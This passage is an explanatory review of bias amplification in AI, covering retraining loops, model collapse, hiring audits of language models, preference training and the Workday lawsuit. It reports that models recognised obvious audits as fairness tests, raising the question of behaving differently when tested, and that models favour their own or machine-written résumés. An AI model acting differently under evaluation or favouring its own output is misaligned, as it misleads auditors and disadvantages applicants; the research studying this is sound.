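The size of δ depends partly on how a model turns probabilities into answers. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of women that don't show whether they are doctors or nurses. Two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse". The table shows what happens to that share if a model twice adds a batch of labels as large as the original dataset, and people add none.

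| Share labelled "nurse" | Always choosing the likeliest label | Choosing labels in proportion to their probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 67% | 67% |
| After one batch | 83% | 67% |
| After two batches | 89% | 67% |

Always choosing the most likely label exaggerates the majority label's share, as it did with the cooking photographs. Sampling labels in proportion to their probabilities gets more individual labels wrong but keeps each label's average share the same if the probabilities match the data.

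Some image classifiers behave like samplers even though they always choose the most likely label. For example, a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training picture would classify about a third of these women as doctors. Earlier research suggests that networks that fit every training example can behave similarly, but this is a conjecture that nobody had shown to hold for language models.

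### Experiments with pictures and text

Taori and Hashimoto tested this kind of retraining on three tasks. In the first, half of the pictures were of dogs and the rest were split among nine other classes. When models supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of pictures labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points after about 90 rounds, while accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When models supplied half of the new labels, the share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4. Accuracy improved because the dataset had grown tenfold. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the small rise in bias.

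The rise stayed well below the theoretical limit, partly because δ shrank as the dataset grew. When the researchers kept the training set at its original size, the bias rose further and came closer to the limit.

The second task used imSitu, the collection of labelled activities in which earlier researchers had found gender amplification. In the activities chosen for the test, women were 70% of the people in the data but 90% in the first model's predictions. With δ at about 0.20, the formula's upper limit for this share is above 100%, so it is not useful. After 16 rounds, women's predicted share was 97% when 80% of the labels came from the model and 95% when half did. Bias towards men also grew. In activities where women were 20–40% of the people, their predicted share fell below 10%, according to an earlier version of the paper by Taori and Hashimoto (2022).

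For the third task, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences from the web, some of them toxic. Models wrote 80% of the new completions. The researchers compared beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, with nucleus sampling, which picks words at random from the more probable options. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. With beam search, the average number per completion rose from 2.5 to 5.7 over 13 rounds, exceeding the theoretical limit. With nucleus sampling, it rose from 0.4 to 0.6.

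The first models' output was less toxic than the data, at 14.5% compared with 23%. With retraining, toxicity stayed at 14.5% under nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% under beam search. The loop exaggerated the model's tendency, in this case towards milder text. The same mathematics shows that if each round of training reduces a bias, the loop can reduce it further.

The researchers then deliberately overfitted the model, training it five times as long so that it would behave more like a sampler. With beam search, its completions ended with 0.8 quotation marks on average instead of 5.7. But they were less coherent, and 25% of their five-word sequences came directly from the training data, up from 11%.

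### The "fairness collapse" experiments

In August 2026, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin reported in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that gender bias can grow before a language model's general performance falls much. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 27,752 short professional biographies from the Bias in Bios collection. The sample had equal numbers of biographies from each of 28 professions, but not equal numbers of men and women.

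The researchers first trained the model on these human-written biographies. They then ran five rounds in which the latest model wrote a new set of biographies, which replaced the previous set as training data. Two choices gave four versions of the experiment:

- **Writing.** The model either continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a human biography, or wrote a whole biography after seeing three human examples.
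- **Training.** Each round either continued training the latest model or restarted from the same initial model.

The main bias measure was the equal-opportunity gap. For each biography, the model chose between the person's real profession and a similar one, such as physician for a nurse. For each profession, the researchers took the difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women. They then squared these differences, averaged them and took the square root.

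They also used three measures based on the probabilities the model gives to text. One compares how predictable women's and men's biographies are to the model. CrowS-Pairs compares stereotyped sentences with nearly identical alternatives, and SoFA measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the gendered term in it. The table shows the results after the fifth round.

| Measure | Human data only (start) | Continued training, 30-token openings | Continued training, three examples | Restarted training, 30-token openings | Restarted training, three examples |
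|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity gap, in points | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| Predictability gap, women's versus men's biographies | −0.093 | −0.106 | −0.106 | −0.094 | −0.095 |
| CrowS-Pairs, likelihood gap | 2.93 | 4.05 | 3.93 | 2.98 | 3.30 |
| CrowS-Pairs, stereotyped sentence preferred | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 61.6% |
| SoFA bias score | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
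| Accuracy at choosing professions | 80.1% | 77.4% | 71.7% | 78.0% | 81.8% |
| MMLU, a general knowledge test | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% | 39.1% | 37.3% |

The clearest evidence is that the equal-opportunity gap rose in the first round of all four versions, by 2.7 to 4.3 points, while MMLU scores fell by at most 1.6 points. In a control experiment with continued training on human biographies, the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2 points. The gap changed much more for some professions than on average. With continued training on 30-token openings, the model's accuracy was 20.5 points higher for male attorneys than for female attorneys at the start and 49 points higher at the end. The alternative to "attorney" was "paralegal", so the model was increasingly mistaking female attorneys for paralegals.

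The measures disagree. The SoFA score rose in every version, but the preference for stereotyped sentences ended lower than it started in two of the four. In the version that combined continued training with three examples, the equal-opportunity gap peaked at 18.8 points in the second round and then returned almost to its starting point. By then the MMLU score was about the same as random guessing, so the gap probably shrank because the model was failing, not because it had become fairer.

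The predictability gap is poor evidence against synthetic data, because it grew almost as much in the control experiment, to −0.103. The control model's MMLU score also fell to 34.6%, so repeated training on biographies caused much of the loss of general knowledge, regardless of who wrote them. Proskurina and colleagues point out that the models became better at predicting their training text as bias grew. But they measured this on each round's own training data, and synthetic text may be easier to predict.

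These results show that fairness can get worse before a standard test reveals a problem, but they are weak evidence about frontier models. The model was tiny by current standards, each round replaced all of its training data, and the biographies were in English and covered only gender and occupation. The tables have no error bars, and some changes look erratic. For example, the gap for people who work as models favoured women by 21 points in one round and men by 24 in the next. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently.

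*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in somewhat larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers simulated a service that loses users from one group, so each round contained fewer prompts from that group. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B continued news articles, a growing share of which were right-leaning. After three rounds of further training on its own output, the share of right-leaning continuations rose from 56% to 71%. Training on real articles in the same changing mix raised it to only 60%, so most of the increase came from the synthetic text. The model's MMLU score fell by less than two points.

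Wang and colleagues found that political bias increased but a different kind of bias shrank. In a mathematics task, the gap in accuracy between easy and hard problems narrowed, but overall accuracy also fell, and the narrower gap was not an improvement for anyone.

### Model collapse

Bias amplification is different from model collapse, in which models lose rare content over generations of training on synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage of collapse, when rare content disappears, and a late stage, when the output becomes narrow and no longer reflects the original data.

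Suppose that one biography in 1,000 mentions an unusual career. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new biographies by sampling. The chance that none of them mentions the career is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on these biographies has no examples of the career. Sampling doesn't change the proportion on average, but in any one chain of models the career will eventually disappear. Sampling can therefore prevent bias amplification without preventing model collapse. Many models also leave out the least probable options when they write, which removes rare content faster. *Future of AI Models* (2025) notes that synthetic data tends to contain too many common features and too few rare ones.

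A collapsing model can still give correct answers. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained language models on logical expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The models kept producing correct expressions, but these became less varied.

Bias can also grow when model collapse is under control. In Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification*, GPT-2 became more right-leaning with each round of training on political news it had generated. Overfitting and keeping old data did not stop this, even when they controlled collapse, and bias and collapse appeared to involve different groups of neurons. Overfitting did reduce the excess quotation marks in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment, so a remedy for one bias may not work for another.

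The two problems can still reinforce each other. If a model stops writing about male dietitians because they are rare, later models will associate the job more strongly with women. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that losing uncommon perspectives in this way can leave a model with an exaggerated version of the earlier model's social biases.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

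Keeping the old data helps, because each new batch is then a smaller share of the total. Suppose that a model estimates a single average. The first batch of data comes from people, and each later batch comes from the latest model. A batch on its own has a random error whose square averages 1. After n batches, the expected squared error is:

replacing the old data: n

adding to the old data: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which is always below 1.65

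When the developer keeps every batch, the nth batch moves the estimate by only 1/n of its random error. After ten batches, the expected squared error is 10 if each batch replaces the last and 1.55 if the batches accumulate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that shows the same contrast for a type of linear regression, as long as each round has more examples than the regression has dimensions.

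Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse or only delays it (*A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, 2025). Part of the dispute is about what collapse means, and *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts at least eight definitions. In the example, accumulation prevents collapse if collapse means error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) instead compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. If all ten batches had come from people, the expected squared error would be 0.1, so by that standard the model with an error of 1.55 has collapsed.

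*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard statistical conditions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases outside those conditions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Accumulation has had mixed effects on bias. Wang and colleagues found that it only slowed the growth of right-leaning output in the news task. In another task, which measured whether models preferred non-creative answers, accumulation kept the bias close to the level seen with real data.

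### Filtering, human data and balanced synthetic data

Developers can filter synthetic data before training on it. Wang and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write four responses to each prompt, scored them for fluency and similarity to the real continuation, and selected more from the disadvantaged group. On the news task, this limited bias better than the four alternatives they tried, including accumulation. On the other task, only accumulation did better. The similarity score needs human text for comparison, and the researchers warn that badly chosen scoring rules could add bias. Selecting responses by score is also close to preference training, which can introduce its own biases.

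Simpler filters may fix one problem and leave another. Taori and Hashimoto tried removing the examples their model was least confident about. Removing 20% stopped the growth in quotation marks, but toxicity still drifted from its level in the human data. Most work on filtering aims to improve quality, not fairness. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, for instance, proposes a way of selecting training images that improved image generators' output and made it less dependent on memorised examples. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes having a strong model answer a small selection of synthetic questions and adding the results to all earlier data, but it too defines collapse by performance.

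Developers can also try to keep model output out of the training data. Google researchers began watermarking their translation model's output because they worried that the model would learn from its own translations online, according to the 2022 version of Taori and Hashimoto's paper. A watermark only helps developers who can detect it, so a company may still train on text from its competitors' models.

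In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, raising the share of fresh human data among new examples from 10% to 50% cuts the limit from 10δ to 2δ. Briesch and colleagues found that fresh data slowed the loss of variety but did not stop it. Human data can also reduce a bias that a model already has. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models initially preferred their own summaries to those written by people or other models. Further training on human text reduced this preference the most, and synthetic text from several models reduced it slightly more than text from one. The study tested only one round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen in a loop.

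Developers can also use synthetic data to reduce a disparity by adding examples of people under-represented in the original data. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that adding enough examples to make the groups equal in size may not reduce the disparity most, especially if the developer also wants to preserve accuracy. Adding examples gives a group more weight in training, and any difference between those examples and real people can add a new bias. Synthetic answers had mixed effects in the tests on English learners' schoolwork, so developers need to check the effect on real examples from each group.

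## Language models that screen job applicants

In the retraining experiments, models learned from text that earlier models had written. Hiring models may also have to evaluate such text, because an applicant can use one language model to polish a résumé and an employer can use another to score it before a recruiter decides whom to interview. The score may depend on the applicant's name or writing style, and a recruiter who trusts it may make biased interview decisions.

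### Audits that change only the name

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. They took about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of candidates for each. One candidate in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The models assessed one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

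GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It said yes to only the white candidate 953 times and to only the Black candidate 443 times, so the gap was:

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

Human employers have shown a similar gap. When Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). Gao and colleagues put the same gap at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation.

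The later models either had no clear racial gap or favoured Black names. The table shows six of the 14.

| Model | Race gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | Not significant |
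| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black names, by as much as 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Ten of the 12 later models tested on gender favoured women. Three of these results could easily be due to chance, given how many models the study compared.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align later models with human values caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test any model before and after that training. The contrast between generations also depends on a single model from 2023.

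Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no clear bias in five more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent the models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated candidates with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, and shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

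The study could have missed small gaps, especially in lending and medicine, where its rankings were less precise. It used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and names were the only sign of race or gender.

### How the question changes the result

Models may behave differently when a test is obvious. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four copies of one profile under names from different racial groups, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked later what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also ranked the copies equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties do not prove that the models were suppressing a racial preference. The models may have ranked the profiles equally only because they were otherwise identical.

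The researchers therefore also mixed stronger and weaker candidates, as in a real pile of applications. The models then ranked the candidates properly and rarely described the request as a fairness test. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect in the rankings, although the difference between the two was within the margin of error.

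Rewording the instructions had almost no effect on the models' ratings of Black candidates when the researchers compared Black and white names on the same applications. In an initial comparison, Black candidates' ratings were 0.32 points lower with the reworded instructions, but the Black and white names in that sample had appeared on different applications.

Adding realistic context to the prompt can have a much larger effect. According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that simple instructions to avoid bias then stopped working, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Separate averages for race and gender can also hide a disadvantage for people of a particular race and gender. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black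 men.

The result also depends on what the employer asks the model to do. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions.

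The male and female versions had different names, titles and pronouns, and the men's résumés used words such as "decisive" where the women's used words such as "empathetic". To separate these effects, the researchers varied the descriptions independently of the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés with four of the models. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. Much of the original gap therefore came from the descriptions.

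These results are compatible with the audits that found a preference for women, because a model could recommend more women for interview and still suggest paying them less. An employer that checked only its shortlist would not notice the difference in suggested pay.

### How preference training can exaggerate a majority taste

Developers train most chat models on human preferences, which can make a majority taste stronger in the model than it was among the people who supplied the data. The usual method has three steps:

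1. People compare pairs of responses and choose the one they prefer.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses so that the scores predict these choices.
3. The language model learns to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting probabilities.

The reward model usually assumes that:

share who prefer A to B = exp(reward of A) ÷ [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

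If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, 73% of people should choose A. The third step then maximises:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution makes each response's final probability proportional to:

starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

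Suppose A is a boastful way to summarise someone's career and B is a modest one. Raters choose A 73% of the time. Before training, the model writes A 60% of the time, so the odds of A are 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. If β is 0.5, training multiplies those odds by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.4, which gives odds of 11.1 to 1. The trained model therefore writes A about 92% of the time.

The table shows the final share of A for other settings, with the same raters.

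| Starting share of A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 60% | 80% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The model matches the raters when β is 1 and it starts with no preference between A and B. A weaker penalty exaggerates the majority's preference. With no penalty, even a 51% majority would lead the model to write A every time, just as the most accurate labels for indistinguishable cooks were all "woman". The starting model's preference can also outweigh the raters', as in the top left of the table, where A remains the less common answer.

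In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the model practically ignores minority preferences. They show that this can happen even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. More data from raters would not solve the problem, because the training objective causes it.

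Experiments tested the idea on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For random pairs of responses, the starting models often gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Training with the usual penalty tends to preserve such extreme starting odds. But this is only indirect evidence that the models ignored minority opinions, because a long response is less probable than a short one simply for containing more words, and two very differently worded responses may express the same opinion.

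Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety. The objective becomes the average of (reward − log of the response's probability), which is highest when each response's probability is proportional to exp(reward). In the example, the model would write A 73% of the time, whatever its starting probabilities.

The first version of this method made OPT-1.3B produce very unnatural text. A second version gave the bonus only to responses that were reasonably likely under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences, the measure the method was designed to improve, by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT, so most of the mismatch remained.

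Matching the raters is also not always desirable. If 73% of them correctly choose the better-qualified candidate, an employer would want the model to choose that candidate every time. The experiments did not involve hiring, so they do not show that preference training caused any of the gaps in the audits.

### Do models prefer machine-written résumés?

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing. They started with 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models became common. Seven widely used models and two smaller ones each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, using the facts in the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the stronger one. The researchers measured:

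self-preference = (share of pairs in which the model chooses its own text) − (share in which it chooses the other text)

A model that chose its own summary in 91 of 100 pairs and the other summary in 9 would have a self-preference of 82%. When the other summary was written by a human, the major models' self-preference ranged from 67% to 82%, even after the researchers controlled for quality.

Writing quality could have explained the preference, since many people use language models because the models write clearly. To test this, Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as length, vocabulary and tone, and for how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. They also had 18 people recruited online judge which summary in each pair was better, without knowing who or what had written it. The researchers could then check whether a model chose its own summaries more often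 than human ones of similar quality.

Better writing therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole preference. However, length and tone are rough measures of quality, and only three people judged each comparison between two sources, with each person seeing 30 pairs.

It is also unclear whether the models favour their own writing or machine writing in general. Xu and colleagues attribute the bias to models' ability to recognise their own text. But GPT-4o, whose self-preference against human writing was over 80%, showed no consistent preference for its own summaries over those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 did prefer its own, by 69% against Llama 3.3 70B and 28% against GPT-4o. A general preference for machine-written text would fit GPT-4o's results better. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reports that Laurito and colleagues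 (2025) found such a preference.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If 10% of applicants with human-written résumés were shortlisted, 12.3% to 16% of those who used the employer's model would be. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. It might be smaller in practice, because the models in the main experiment compared only résumé summaries, not the candidates' experience.

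The researchers reduced the preference for machine writing over human writing by 17% to 63% with two methods. They either told the model to ignore where a résumé came from or combined its votes with those of smaller models that had a weaker preference for their own text. An employer that tested its system only for race and gender gaps would not detect this preference, so it would not know to use either method.

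### Recruiters who follow a biased model

Human recruiters may adopt a model's bias instead of correcting its mistakes. In a hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues (2025), people who worked with a moderately biased model favoured the same racial groups as the model. According to Marin-Llobet and colleagues, participants resisted only when the bias was extreme. *BiasLab* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, and reports that people chose the model's favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, but chose candidates from each group at equal rates when they worked without AI.

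People can also pick up an AI's bias and apply it before they see its answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) report experiments with 1,401 participants. In the first, 50 people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and said whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as sad.

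The researchers suspected that the network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. They tested this by training it on two artificial sets of answers, each with 53% labelled "sad". The network's bias stayed at three percentage points when the labels were otherwise accurate. When the labels were random, it output "sad" every time, because the only useful pattern in the data was that "sad" was the more common label.

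New participants then judged 300 sets of faces. After each answer, they saw someone else's answer or the network's, and could change their own. The researchers also misled some participants about where the answers came from. The table shows how often people said "sad" before they saw the other answer. Each row represents 50 people.

| Source of the other answers | What participants believed | "Sad" answers, first block to last |
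|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| AI | Another person | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| Other people | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| Other people | Another person | No significant change |

Both the AI's more biased answers and the belief that they came from an AI contributed to the effect. Participants who knew they were seeing an AI's answers changed their own in 33% of the cases where the two disagreed, compared with 11% for those who knew they were seeing another person's answers.

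In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points raised people's average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about equally strong.

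The third experiment is the closest to hiring. Participants looked at photographs of six people of different races and genders and chose who was most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the AI image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of these pictures showed white men. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32% to 38%. It did not rise significantly in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

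None of these people were hiring anyone, and the researchers do not know how long the effects last. But a recruiter who has used a biased model for months may not be an independent check on it. Later models could then learn from the recruiter's decisions, creating a feedback loop through the recruiter.

### Do language models always amplify bias?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that language models amplify human bias instead of just reflecting it, and that many biases grow stronger in newer models. Plečko (2026) found a more mixed pattern in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which compared ten openly available models with US survey data on monthly marijuana use, diabetes and income. The study compared white people with Black and Hispanic people on marijuana use and diabetes, and men with women on income.

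Plečko separated each disparity into three parts. For marijuana use, one part comes from differences in the groups' age and sex, and another arises through education and income. The third, the direct effect, remains after accounting for these factors. To find out what a model assumed, Plečko gave it some facts about a person and asked for a short story that supplied the rest. A second model then extracted the details from the story.

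The stories replaced the real data in three stages, first only the outcome, then also details such as education and income, and finally everything. Measuring three effects at each stage in three datasets gave 27 effects per model. A model could amplify or dampen each effect, or reverse it by putting the other group ahead. The table shows four of the ten models.

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
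|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

No model amplified more than 44% of the effects. Some of the reversals were large. In the survey, the direct effect lowered marijuana use among Black and Hispanic people by 3.8 percentage points relative to white people, but with Gemma 3 27B it raised use by 4.3 points. For diabetes, the direct effect on Black and Hispanic people's risk went from 5.7 points higher to 1.8 points lower with Qwen 3.5 27B. A medical tool that underestimated their risk in this way could miss patients who need testing.

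The percentages are less precise than they look. The categories have no minimum size, so a model can count as reversing an effect that was close to zero. In the survey, for instance, the effect of race on marijuana use through education and income was only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of 0.7. The 27 effects also overlap, and none of them concerns hiring. Still, the large reversals refute the claim that models always amplify real-world disparities, and the hiring audits that found preferences for Black and female names also count against it.

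A weaker version of the claim may hold for less visible biases. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues (2024) in which models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when the same content was written in African American English and Standard American English, several models were more likely to assign the speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs. An audit that changes only the name on a résumé would not detect this dialect bias.

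### The Workday lawsuit

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells hiring software, in 2023. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). The case is a proposed class action, and the plaintiffs also allege discrimination against women.

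On 22 June 2026, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' recent additions to the case, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday had argued that California's discrimination laws do not apply when it screens people outside the state for jobs elsewhere. Lin disagreed because the company allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters.

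She also allowed a claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act that the software can reject people because of indirect signs of disability or illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it.

Workday says the allegations are false. It says its technology looks only at qualifications, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

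The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The plaintiffs have not yet proved that the software caused their rejections, or that it treated members of these groups worse than similarly qualified applicants. The audits of GPT, Llama and other general-purpose models cannot answer these questions, because they tested different software on invented candidates. Workday's records would be better evidence if they show how its software assessed real applicants and what employers did with the results.
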